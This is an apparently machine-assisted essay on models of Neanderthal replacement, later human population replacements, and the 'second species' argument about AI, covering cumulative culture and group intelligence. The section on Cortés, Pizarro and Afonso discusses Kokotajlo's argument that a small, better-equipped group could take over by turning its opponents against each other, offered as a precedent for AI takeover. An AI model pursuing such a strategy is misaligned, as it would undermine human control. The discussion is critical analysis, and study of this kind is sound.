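$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + b_{12}N_2}{M_1}\right)$$

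$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + b_{21}N_1}{M_2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of people in a region, and the left-hand side is its rate of change. The growth rate $r$ is how fast the population would grow if food were plentiful. The carrying capacity $M$ is the largest population the region can feed. The coefficient $b_{12}$ is the harm that one extra modern human does to Neanderthals, relative to the harm that one extra Neanderthal would do. It is 0 if the two populations live off entirely different things and 1 if they live off exactly the same things. The bracket is the unused share of the region's capacity. When it is negative, deaths outnumber births.

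Now suppose that modern humans have filled the region, so $N_2 = M_2$, and only a few Neanderthals are left. The Neanderthals can recover only if

$$M_1 > b_{12}M_2$$

If $b_{12}$ is 0.5, the Neanderthals die out once the region can feed more than twice as many modern humans as Neanderthals. If it is 0.9, a capacity 12 percent higher for modern humans is enough. The more the two populations' needs overlap, the smaller the advantage needed for complete replacement. Better spears would raise $M_2$, but so would warmer clothing, a wider diet or a body that needs less food.

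### How small advantages compound

Suppose two populations start out equal in number, and one of them grows by a fraction $s$ more than the other in every generation. It will outnumber the other by 100 to 1 after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln(1+s)} \text{ generations}$$

An advantage of 1 percent takes about 460 generations, or about 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. An advantage of 5 percent takes about 94 generations, or about 2,400 years. The 29-year generations that geneticists used to date the interbreeding would make both times about a sixth longer. In a population that is just replacing itself, a 1 percent advantage means one extra surviving child for every 50 couples.

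A small difference is enough to produce such an advantage. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues estimated from data on living hunter-gatherers that a population with room to expand grows by about 0.8 percent a year, or roughly 20 percent a generation (*Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, 2019). If both populations could grow at that rate and relied on exactly the same resources, a region that could feed 5 percent more modern humans than Neanderthals would give modern humans an advantage of about 1 percent a generation.

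Small declines in survival compound in the same way. *Living on the edge* models Neanderthal births and deaths. In the model, a reduction in survival of only 0.4 percent leads to extinction in 10,000 years, and a reduction of a little under 1.5 percent among the youngest children leads to extinction in less than 2,000 years. Complete replacement therefore does not imply a large gap between Neanderthals and modern humans in intelligence or any other trait.

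In some places, though, the change seems to have been too fast for a 1 percent advantage to explain. Djakovic and colleagues estimated that the two populations shared France and northern Spain for only 50 to 75 generations. To go from being outnumbered 100 to 1 to outnumbering Neanderthals 100 to 1 in that time through growth alone, modern humans needed an advantage of 13 to 20 percent a generation, or about 2.3 to 2.4 surviving children per couple where Neanderthals had two. The figure would be lower if more modern humans arrived from elsewhere. Even if none did, a difference this large need not reflect intelligence. Vaesen and colleagues cite data showing that the average time between births ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years among living hunter-gatherers, and nobody attributes that range to differences in the parents' intelligence.

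### A cultural advantage between equal minds

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, added culture to the competition equations. In their model, larger populations produce more innovations, and a higher level of culture lets a region feed more people. Because each raises the other, a population without competitors can stabilize either at a large size with a high level of culture or at a small size with a low level, and accidents of history may decide which.

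A small group of modern humans with a rich culture could then drive out a larger population of equally intelligent Neanderthals. Gilpin and colleagues found this more likely when populations grow faster than cultures change, presumably because this leaves the losing side less time to catch up. In Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016), Feldman said the modelling suggested that modern humans' advantage did not necessarily come from a mutation that changed the brain.

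Wakano and colleagues extended the model to populations spreading across a landscape. They tracked how many people had a useful skill, such as making very small stone blades. Once enough people in a region have the skill, the region's carrying capacity jumps from a low value $M_L$ to a high value $M_H$. In one version, the two populations are identical in every parameter, including learning ability. If the competition coefficient is greater than $M_L/M_H$, a population stuck at the low value cannot survive alongside one at the high value. For example, if the skill doubles the number of people a region can feed, a coefficient just over 0.5 is enough to eliminate the population at the low value.

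The same model also shows how a small difference in intelligence could have large effects. In the long run a fraction $\theta$ of each population has the skill, and this fraction is higher for people who learn more easily or forget less. Suppose a region needs 100 skilled people to reach the higher capacity. A population with $\theta = 0.10$ needs 1,000 members, while one with $\theta = 0.11$ needs only about 910. If the region can feed 950 people without the skill, only the second population will reach the higher capacity. But $\theta$ is also higher when the skill itself is easier to learn, so in the model an easier skill has the same effect as greater intelligence.

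Both models assume that modern humans arrived with a cultural advantage or later gained one, but don't explain why. Villa and Roebroeks found little sign of such an advantage in the archaeological remains the two populations left before Neanderthals disappeared. Feldman himself later helped build a model that doesn't assume such an advantage.

### Migration and luck

*A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017) simulates the replacement without giving either population an advantage. In the simulation, Europe and the Near East hold a fixed number of hunter-gatherer bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes over its territory. Occasionally the copy comes from Africa, where all the bands are modern humans.

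Most of the migrant bands die out, but more modern humans can always arrive, whereas Neanderthals cannot return once they are extinct. Replacement is therefore certain eventually, however rare migration is and whatever the sizes of the two populations.

If Neanderthals could also migrate to Africa, either side could win. Kolodny and Feldman found that the ratio of the two sides' chances of winning is close to the square of the ratio of their population sizes. If modern humans had ten times as many bands, and each band was equally likely to migrate, they would be nearly 100 times as likely as Neanderthals to be the survivors. A larger population sends out more migrants, and outsiders are less likely to take over its territory by chance.

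Kolodny and Feldman checked whether this process would be fast enough, assuming that the two populations overlapped for 12,000 years across Europe and the Near East. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if each territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years, or 24 times in all. Sümer and colleagues give a shorter overlap for Europe, of at least 5,000 years. Fitting 24 changes into 5,000 years would require one about every 200 years. Anthropologists have reported rates in that range for traditional farming societies, though hunter-gatherers may be different. Luck is therefore a possible explanation, but this test does not show that the model is correct.

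The model fits the earlier encounters, in which modern humans arrived and then disappeared, well. A few such failures would be expected if the outcome depended on luck, whereas a strong advantage should have made modern humans' numbers rise fairly steadily once they gained a foothold. Kolodny and Feldman also point out that the full set of new tools and art did not appear in Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years after the Neanderthals' replacement, so modern humans evidently spread into new continents without it.

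Luck can even outweigh a real advantage when a population is small. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that an advantage of up to perhaps 1 percent may have little effect when only hundreds or thousands of people are involved. The compounding calculation works only in populations large enough for luck to average out.

The model depends heavily on the assumption that migrants kept coming from Africa while few or no Neanderthals went the other way. Wakano and colleagues note that nobody has a compelling explanation for why modern humans were more numerous. If they were more numerous because they were better at getting food, the model still depends on modern humans having an advantage, but in Africa.

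### Small populations

Vaesen and colleagues left modern humans out of their model. They gave simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern humans and followed them for up to 10,000 years. Inbreeding alone put only the smallest populations, of about 50 people, at risk of extinction.

Low numbers were more dangerous for another reason. In a sparse population it is harder to find a partner, or helpers for hunting and childcare, so people have fewer children. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Vaesen and colleagues wrote the share of women who give birth each year as

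$$E = 0.33 \times \frac{N}{N + A}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $A$ is the strength of the effect. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulation runs ended in extinction once $A$ reached 301. At that point about a quarter of the women gave birth each year instead of a third, so the typical gap between births was four years instead of three. Gaps of four years are ordinary among living hunter-gatherers. With the death rates in the model, however, they are enough to make a population shrink.

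Ancient DNA has since provided evidence against part of this explanation. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals and found no build-up of harmful mutations and no loss of genetic diversity over time. Neanderthals were therefore probably not in a slow genetic decline, although they could have had a constant handicap. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding made Neanderthals at least 40 percent less fit than modern humans. If that were a difference in growth, the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals would rise 100-fold in only nine generations, so the estimate cannot be taken literally. But even a much smaller difference would have given modern humans an advantage unrelated to intelligence.

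The timing of the extinction is a more serious difficulty. Neanderthals survived for nearly 400,000 years, for much of that time in small populations. If they had been equally likely to die out at any point in that span, the chance of this happening within about 5,000 years of modern humans settling in Europe would be just over 1 percent. The arrival of modern humans almost certainly contributed to their extinction. Vaesen and colleagues accept that it may have hastened the extinction, because modern human groups living between Neanderthal groups would have cut them off from one another. Modern humans could have isolated Neanderthals in this way without being better than them at anything.

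### Food, climate and connections

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across a map while the climate changed. Sudden swings in climate mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but were not the main cause of the extinction. The simulated Neanderthals died out realistically only when Timmermann made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food. His institute, the IBS Center for Climate Physics, quotes him as calling the Neanderthals' disappearance "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

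Timmermann's model gives the most support of any of these to a sizeable advantage. But the simulation only assigns a number to how well people exploit food, without explaining what causes it. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020), Timmermann suggested better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems or higher birth rates as possible explanations. Only hunting techniques have much to do with intelligence. His finding that an advantage was necessary also depends on the rest of his model, since Kolodny and Feldman produced a replacement without any advantage.

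There is independent evidence that food mattered. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying* found that the two populations overlapped longest where small and medium-sized grazing animals were most plentiful. Where the land was poor or unreliable, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon after. This pattern fits competition for food, although poor land would have supported fewer Neanderthals even without competition.

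Researchers disagree about whether Neanderthals were already declining before modern humans arrived. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simulation of Spain and Portugal they were, and were confined mainly to refuges on the coast. A severe cold spell probably made their situation worse. But Wakano and colleagues cite evidence that the Neanderthal population in Germany may have been at its largest just before modern humans arrived. Both could be right, since the two regions had different climates.

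Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, used the locations of archaeological sites to map where each population could have lived. According to *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* (St-Cyr-Leroux, 2026), the areas that suited modern humans were better connected than those that suited Neanderthals, particularly in central and eastern Europe. Burke thinks these connections worked as a safety net, because a band in trouble could learn where the animals had gone or move in with relatives for a while. She concludes that neither climate nor competition alone can explain the Neanderthals' extinction, and that the mix of causes varied by region. The maps show where networks were possible, but not whether modern humans were also better at maintaining them.

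### Interbreeding

Neanderthals might also have disappeared by merging into the modern human population. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, imagine small groups of modern humans joining Neanderthal communities again and again. If newcomers make up a fraction $\chi$ of the community each time, the Neanderthal share of its genes after $j$ arrivals is

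$$q_j = (1-\chi)^j$$

If newcomers make up 5 percent of the community once a century, the Neanderthal share falls to half a percent after about 10,300 years, even if the newcomers are no fitter, cleverer or more violent than the Neanderthals. Amadei and colleagues conclude that small but regular immigration could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

Absorption is the explanation that fits the evidence worst. If it was the main cause, the last Neanderthals should have had a great deal of modern human ancestry, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no recent modern human ancestry in any of the late Neanderthals they examined. Before those results came out, Amadei and colleagues suggested that the people geneticists can still recognise as Neanderthals came from rare communities that stayed isolated. That becomes harder to believe as the number of such people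 grows. Absorption is also slow. For it to finish within 5,000 years, newcomers would have to make up about 10 percent of every community each century. Interbreeding clearly happened, but it was probably a side effect of the replacement.

Competition between populations of unequal size, with luck deciding many local outcomes, fits the evidence better than any single cause. It explains the timing and the earlier failures but leaves open what gave modern humans their advantage, if they had one.

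### Replacement among modern humans

Large replacements have also happened among modern humans. About 8,500 years ago, farmers whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey began to spread across Europe, where hunter-gatherers lived. Within a few thousand years, most Europeans had mainly farmer ancestry. There is no evidence that the farmers were more intelligent, but farming allowed the same land to feed many more people.

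Geneticists have also applied the competition equations to this case. *Ancient mitochondrial diversity reveals population homogeneity in Neolithic Greece* represents the farmers' advantage only as a higher carrying capacity. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* estimates from ancient DNA that the effective population of farmers (roughly the number of breeding adults) was three to seven times that of hunter-gatherers. It puts the competition coefficient at only about 0.2, perhaps because the first farmers settled land that hunter-gatherers were not using.

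With a coefficient of 0.2, the survival condition given earlier implies that hunter-gatherers die out only if the land can feed more than five times as many farmers as hunter-gatherers. Five is in the middle of the estimated range, which may be why the two groups lived side by side for so long in central Europe. The comparison is rough, because effective population is not the same as carrying capacity. Hunting and gathering can also disappear faster than the people who practised it, because some of them took up farming or had children with farmers. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* includes assimilation alongside competition and growth for this reason.

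In Britain, people who used a style of pottery called Bell Beaker later largely replaced the descendants of those farmers. They began to arrive from the continent around 2450 BC, and within a few centuries they accounted for about 90 percent of the ancestry of people in Britain. The earlier inhabitants had built most of Stonehenge, so it is hard to call them backward. Archaeologists do not know why the change was so complete. Disease, an already shrinking population and continued immigration are all possible causes.

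Neanderthal populations also replaced one another. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most of the last European Neanderthals to a single group that began to diversify in south-western France about 65,000 years ago and then spread across the continent. The Neanderthal range had already shrunk, probably because of the climate, and the survivors' descendants filled the space when conditions improved. If a different species had spread this way, many people would have taken it as a sign of superior intelligence.

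### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Power can change hands much faster than one population can replace another. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with a few hundred Spaniards, and by August 1521 he had destroyed the Aztec state. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the same period. Nobody has evidence that the Europeans were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

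Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, has used these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from 2020, he argues that a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can gain control by exploiting divisions among its opponents and using most of their strength for its own ends. He had heard from Grace, among others, that a group must become more powerful than the rest of the world combined before it can take over, and he considers this too simple a view of military takeovers.

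The final assault on the Aztec capital fits that description. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent or less of his army. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a rival city that had sheltered him after the Aztecs drove him out of the capital. The Spanish later betrayed these allies and took control of the whole region.

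Historians attribute the Spanish victories to smallpox, local allies, steel weapons, horses, guns, and commanders with experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro also arrived just after an Inca civil war. Kokotajlo thinks technology and strategy mattered most. Critics replied that disease was the main cause, since it killed a huge share of the population and wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command.

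The order of events in Mexico partly supports each side. Cortés was already holding the Aztec emperor hostage before smallpox reached the country in 1520. He then lost the capital, and took it for good only after the epidemic. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Europeans take over Africa or Asia, and that Afonso succeeded without it. But Afonso also gained the least, because, as one critic observed, he mostly captured trading ports, not whole civilisations.

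Another objection is that Kokotajlo picked three spectacular successes from the many successful campaigns in history, and these are weak evidence of how often such attempts work. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four of them survived. The conquests show that a small group with better technology can sometimes take over a large society, but not that it usually will.

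In the same talk, Kokotajlo said that he had since read more history and had not changed his overall opinion. His more modest claim holds up. A group does not need to be stronger than everyone else combined if it can get its opponents to fight each other. This supports those who worry about AI, but it has little to do with intelligence as tests measure it. The Spaniards' main advantages were other people's inventions, germs they did not understand and quarrels among their enemies.

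The conquests also differ from the end of the Neanderthals in their outcome. The Spanish took control of Mexico, but most of the people they ruled were still indigenous. The early farmers largely replaced Europe's hunter-gatherers, apparently without ever ruling them as a state would.

### What replacement is evidence of

A population that replaces another must have left more surviving descendants. This may have happened because it got more food from the same land, had more people, resisted disease better or was lucky. Since replacements also happen between populations with no suspected difference in intelligence, a replacement is only weak evidence of such a difference.

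A single replacement is weak evidence of a difference in intelligence. Suppose that modern humans would replace a less intelligent population in 80 percent of encounters and an equally intelligent one in 40 percent. Observing one replacement would then double the odds that there was a difference. An encounter without a replacement would cut the odds to a third, because its probability would be 20 percent if there was a difference and 60 percent if there was not. One encounter of each kind would leave the odds at two-thirds of their starting value. These percentages are guesses, and the earliest modern human groups may have been too small for a fair test. But if the last encounter with Neanderthals counts as evidence, so do the earlier ones that did not end in replacement.

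Intelligence may still have played a part. A more inventive population would plausibly find more food in a hard winter, and a slight difference in learning ability could have pushed modern humans over a threshold that Neanderthals never reached. But premise 2 of the argument from hominins is true only if the gap in ability was the cause of the replacement, and the evidence cannot separate its effect from those of birth rates, disease, population size and luck.

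The models do support a different warning, that a population can lose everything to a rival only slightly better at using the same resources if they compete for long enough. This can happen without a large gap in intelligence, but only if both sides need the same things and nothing stops the stronger one from taking them.

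## Individual minds, groups and accumulated culture

Humans decide the future of gorillas, chimpanzees and most other large animals, and people usually attribute this to humans' greater intelligence. A well-known argument about AI rests on that explanation. But a person without anyone else's knowledge would achieve very little, so much of the credit may belong to human groups and what they have learned over thousands of years. If so, individual intelligence may be the wrong thing to compare, whether between two people or two species.

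### The second species argument

AI Impacts gives the argument in three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" with better abilities appeared, humans would lose control of the future; and AI will be that species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarized the argument in 2024 as the thought that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, though he admitted the logic was far from airtight.

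Russell makes the same comparison in his gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. Humans wanted land and timber rather than power over gorillas, but gorillas could not stop them from taking what they wanted.

If the first step refers to the cognitive abilities of a single person, a machine slightly cleverer than any person would already have the advantage, but if it refers to those of humanity as a whole, the machine would have to outperform a civilisation.

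### Chimpanzees and leopards

If intelligence generally brought dominance, clever animals should rule the less clever ones around them. But leopards sometimes kill and eat the chimpanzees that live near them, even though chimpanzees are cleverer. This counterexample, from the online forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, is stronger than Grace's example of elephants not ruling gnats, because elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything. The writer knew of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls it, and suspected that humans have crossed some qualitative divide.

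A reader replied that intelligence becomes a net advantage only once an animal can make better weapons than the ones other animals are born with. Below that point, a big brain needs a lot of food and adds little power. This explanation fits both the leopards and the humans. But only one species has passed that point, so nobody can tell from animals whether more intelligence keeps adding power beyond it.

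Another reader objected that the comparison treats life as a contest like chess, in which the better thinker wins. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats a cleverer opponent, whose best response is to swerve. Such a commitment can protect a weaker party that can do serious damage, as nuclear weapons protect small states, but gorillas can't make a threat like that.

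### A Stone Age genius

Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the ocean. The intelligence behind his power is mostly that of people who lived between Alice's time and his. He also has banks, telephones and millions of people to trade with. Grace concludes that a machine with only one person's intelligence and nobody else's knowledge would achieve almost nothing, perhaps "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

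Explorers have occasionally tested, by accident, whether intelligent people can survive without local knowledge. The anthropologist Robert Boyd, in *Culture*, describes Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845, which was trapped in Arctic ice for two winters. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised families for at least 700 years. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Inuit hunted in much smaller groups and the area may not have been able to feed 129 people in one place. Still, Franklin's men lacked knowledge that no one, however intelligent, could work out in two winters.

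Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is nearly clever enough to acquire alone all the information needed to live in any single habitat. People instead rely on what researchers call cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves until no individual could have invented them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for its importance in his book *The Secret of Our Success*.

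One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that long soaking and toasting make it edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still cause serious harm over the years. A clever cook who dropped a step that seemed useless would notice nothing wrong during the meal, so it is safer to copy the whole process than to reason about which steps are needed.

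### How groups gain and lose skills

In 2004 Henrich published a model of how the size of a group affects its skills. Everyone in a group of $N$ people tries to copy the most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight, and the best of those becomes the next generation's model. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

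where $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short of the original and $\beta$ is how much copies vary. Skills improve only if the group is larger than

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}$$

The group needs about 1,700 people if $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, and about 600 if it is seven times $\beta$. Better learners have a lower $\alpha$, and in the model, lowering $\alpha$ by one $\beta$ has the same effect as making the group 2.7 times as large.

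Henrich used the model to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had simpler tools than people on the Australian mainland. Rising seas cut Tasmania off about 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants later stopped making bone tools. They had the same kind of brains as before, but fewer people to learn from. Some archaeologists have questioned this account, and the evidence that larger populations innovate more is mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that larger populations in Oceania tended to have more complex tools, but that music and language do not clearly change faster in larger populations. The way people are connected may matter more than population size.

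In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) tested the effect of connections between learners, using a computer game in which people and simulated learners made virtual tools. Groups produced more complex tools than any isolated player could in the same time. They did best when large and only partly connected, presumably because separate subgroups try different ideas before combining them. The players' own reasoning also mattered a great deal.

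### Toddlers and apes

If humans owe their success to learning from one another, young children should be much better than apes at social tasks but not at other tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were too young to have learned to read or count properly.

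Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as using someone's pointing gesture to find a reward or solving a puzzle after watching a demonstration. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
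| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone intends | 85 | 59 | 56 |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that the results did not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. Popular accounts go further. For example, the anthropologist Eli Elster writes in UC Davis' *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* that the children did better only at social learning.

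The detailed scores are less clear-cut. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, but the two groups' overall physical scores were level because the children did so badly on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. Without that trial, the children's physical score rises to about 73 percent and the chimpanzees' falls slightly to 67. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Leaving out copying also shrinks the social gap from about 38 percentage points to 20.

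Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that the children and apes in the study differed in more than species. The children had grown up in families where people often point at things, and a parent sat with them during the tests. The apes lived in sanctuaries, did the tests through a barrier and were between 3 and 21 years old. In an earlier experiment on pointing, two apes raised by people did about as well as the children. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* adds that researchers often play games with children before testing them but rarely do this with apes, and that the games may make the children more willing to cooperate.

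These objections weaken the claim that apes are born with much poorer social skills, but they don't support the claim that humans succeed through general intelligence. If anything, they suggest a larger role for upbringing.

The tests may also not detect differences in general ability at all. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If ravens, monkeys and chimpanzees all score about the same, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two are equally clever. Toddlers' scores also don't measure how able an adult human would be without culture, and nobody can ethically raise children without culture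 to find out.

### What culture requires of individuals

In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee named Gua alongside their infant son. For nine months she had the same home and much the same attention, but she never learned to speak and could absorb only a little of the human culture around her. Unlike the difference between Alice and Bob, which comes almost entirely from culture, the difference between Gua and the Kelloggs' son as they grew up would have come mostly from their brains.

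Human power therefore needs both individual ability and learning from others. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* (Taylor-Davies, 2026) simulated foragers learning which mushrooms were safe to eat, and varied how many features of a mushroom each forager could notice. Learning from others helped most at middling levels of ability, because foragers who noticed very little had nobody worth learning from and those who noticed nearly everything needed less help. In this model, foragers need some individual ability before learning from others helps them much.

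Researchers disagree about how much reasoning cumulative culture needs. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some think people must understand causes to improve a tool, while others think copying whoever does best is enough. A 2019 experiment supports the second view. Each person adjusted a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, then passed on their results to the next person. The wheels got faster, but people's understanding of why did not improve.

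### Whether the step can happen again

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding accepts that a huge gap separates humans from chimpanzees but denies that AI could open a similar gap above humans. He thinks the human lead comes from two things that had not existed before: symbolic language, which made science possible, and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Later minds can improve on both but cannot be the first to invent them.

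Vinding also argues that people would understand an advanced AI system better than chimpanzees understand people. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, and economics and game theory would apply to machines competing for resources. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot understand anything abstract, whereas humans can.

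Recent work on animals makes the "zero" doubtful. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if they pulled out a drawer, held it open, put a wooden ball in it and pushed it shut. None worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the trick after watching it at least nine times each. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, published the same year, makes a similar claim for bees in its title.

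Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that other animals also accumulate improvements and pass them on accurately. Human culture is distinctive, in their view, because it has no fixed scope. Elster illustrates this with a chimpanzee looking for the best rock to crack nuts. Once it has found the ideal rock, it can't improve any further. Humans tied the rock to a stick, and the handle then improved cutting and throwing as well.

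If chimpanzees have a little culture and humans have far more, then the gap between them arose from a difference in degree. That undermines Vinding's reassurance, because such differences can arise again. Vinding himself describes the rise of science and technology as gradual. That rise also came long after humans split from chimpanzees, as readers of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* stressed, so the effects of a new ability may take a very long time to show.

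One of those readers argued that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI could differ from humans only in speed. But speed alone might be enough to create a large power gap. Another reader imagined being awake for only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual, and expected to be overwhelmed by the changes after a few such days. It is also unknown whether there is a further, unnoticed threshold, which humans might be unable to describe, just as a chimpanzee could not have described the threshold of accumulating knowledge.

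Vinding is right that people can understand a good deal about machines cleverer than themselves, but understanding an opponent does not prevent defeat. Lee Sedol knew the rules of Go and the aims of the program that beat him. Vinding's argument works better against the narrower claim that one improved brain in one machine would suddenly leap ahead of everyone, because no single brain produced the human lead.

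### Average scores of nations

Some writers think that intelligence explains more of the differences in power between groups than between individuals. Patel relies on the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a nation's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. In a 2011 article, Jones reported that 30 extra IQ points go with about 30 percent higher pay for an individual but about 700 percent higher average pay for a country.

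Jones attributes the difference to spillovers. He argues that people with higher scores tend to save and cooperate more, which also benefits their neighbours. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who built the first high-pressure steam engines and died poor, though Britain gained a great deal from having many people like him. Patel expects AI to gain power in the same way, through automated firms that outcompete others rather than through one machine that outthinks everyone.

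The national IQ figures are too poor to support such precise comparisons. Many come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Their first, in 2002, covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. The figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for the developmentally disabled. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. When the psychologists Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas applied consistent rules for choosing studies in 2010, they got about 82. Neither average is evidence about inborn ability, and Wicherts and his colleagues cautioned that Western tests may not measure the same thing in Africa.

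International school tests, which Jones also draws on, use much better samples. They too show a strong link between scores and national income. But they measure what children have learned, which depends on how good their schools are.

Higher income could also be causing higher test scores, since richer countries have better schools, better food and less disease, all of which raise scores. Between 1932 and 1978, average scores in the United States rose by about 14 points while income per head roughly quadrupled, or about 7 points for each doubling of income. Jones's figures for countries amount to 10 points for each doubling. So if prosperity caused the whole American rise, it could also explain about 70 percent of the pattern across countries without any spillover from intelligence. Much of the link Jones reports could therefore exist even if he were wrong. But this calculation can't show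 that he is wrong, because the American rise has several possible causes and some of them may have boosted growth in turn.

North and South Koreans were one population until 1945, but the South is now more than 20 times as rich per person as the North. Differences in government and trade can evidently make one nation far more powerful than another even when their people have the same ancestors. Patel's broader point, that inventions benefit many people besides the inventor, is sound and doesn't depend on national scores.

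### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as solving puzzles and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, just as individuals do on IQ tests. The researchers called this general ability collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the members' own IQs, and was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took turns speaking.

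Later studies disagree about why some groups perform better than others. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people in 2017 and found that members' IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking made no clear difference. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor in group performance, and reported that how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

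The pooled result is the stronger evidence because it covers many more groups, though some of the same researchers produced it. Averaging partly explains the weak role of individual IQ. If researchers put people in groups of three at random, the groups' average IQs have a standard deviation of about 9 points instead of 15, which makes any effect of IQ harder to see. These groups were also strangers who worked together for a few hours, whereas a company has years to sort out who does what.

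### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World Team had a day for each move, advice from four strong young players and a public forum, and it chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

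The World Team played far better than most of its members could have played alone. But even with tens of thousands of members, it lost to one exceptional player, Kasparov, perhaps because he could keep a whole plan in his head while the voters had to agree on theirs again every day.

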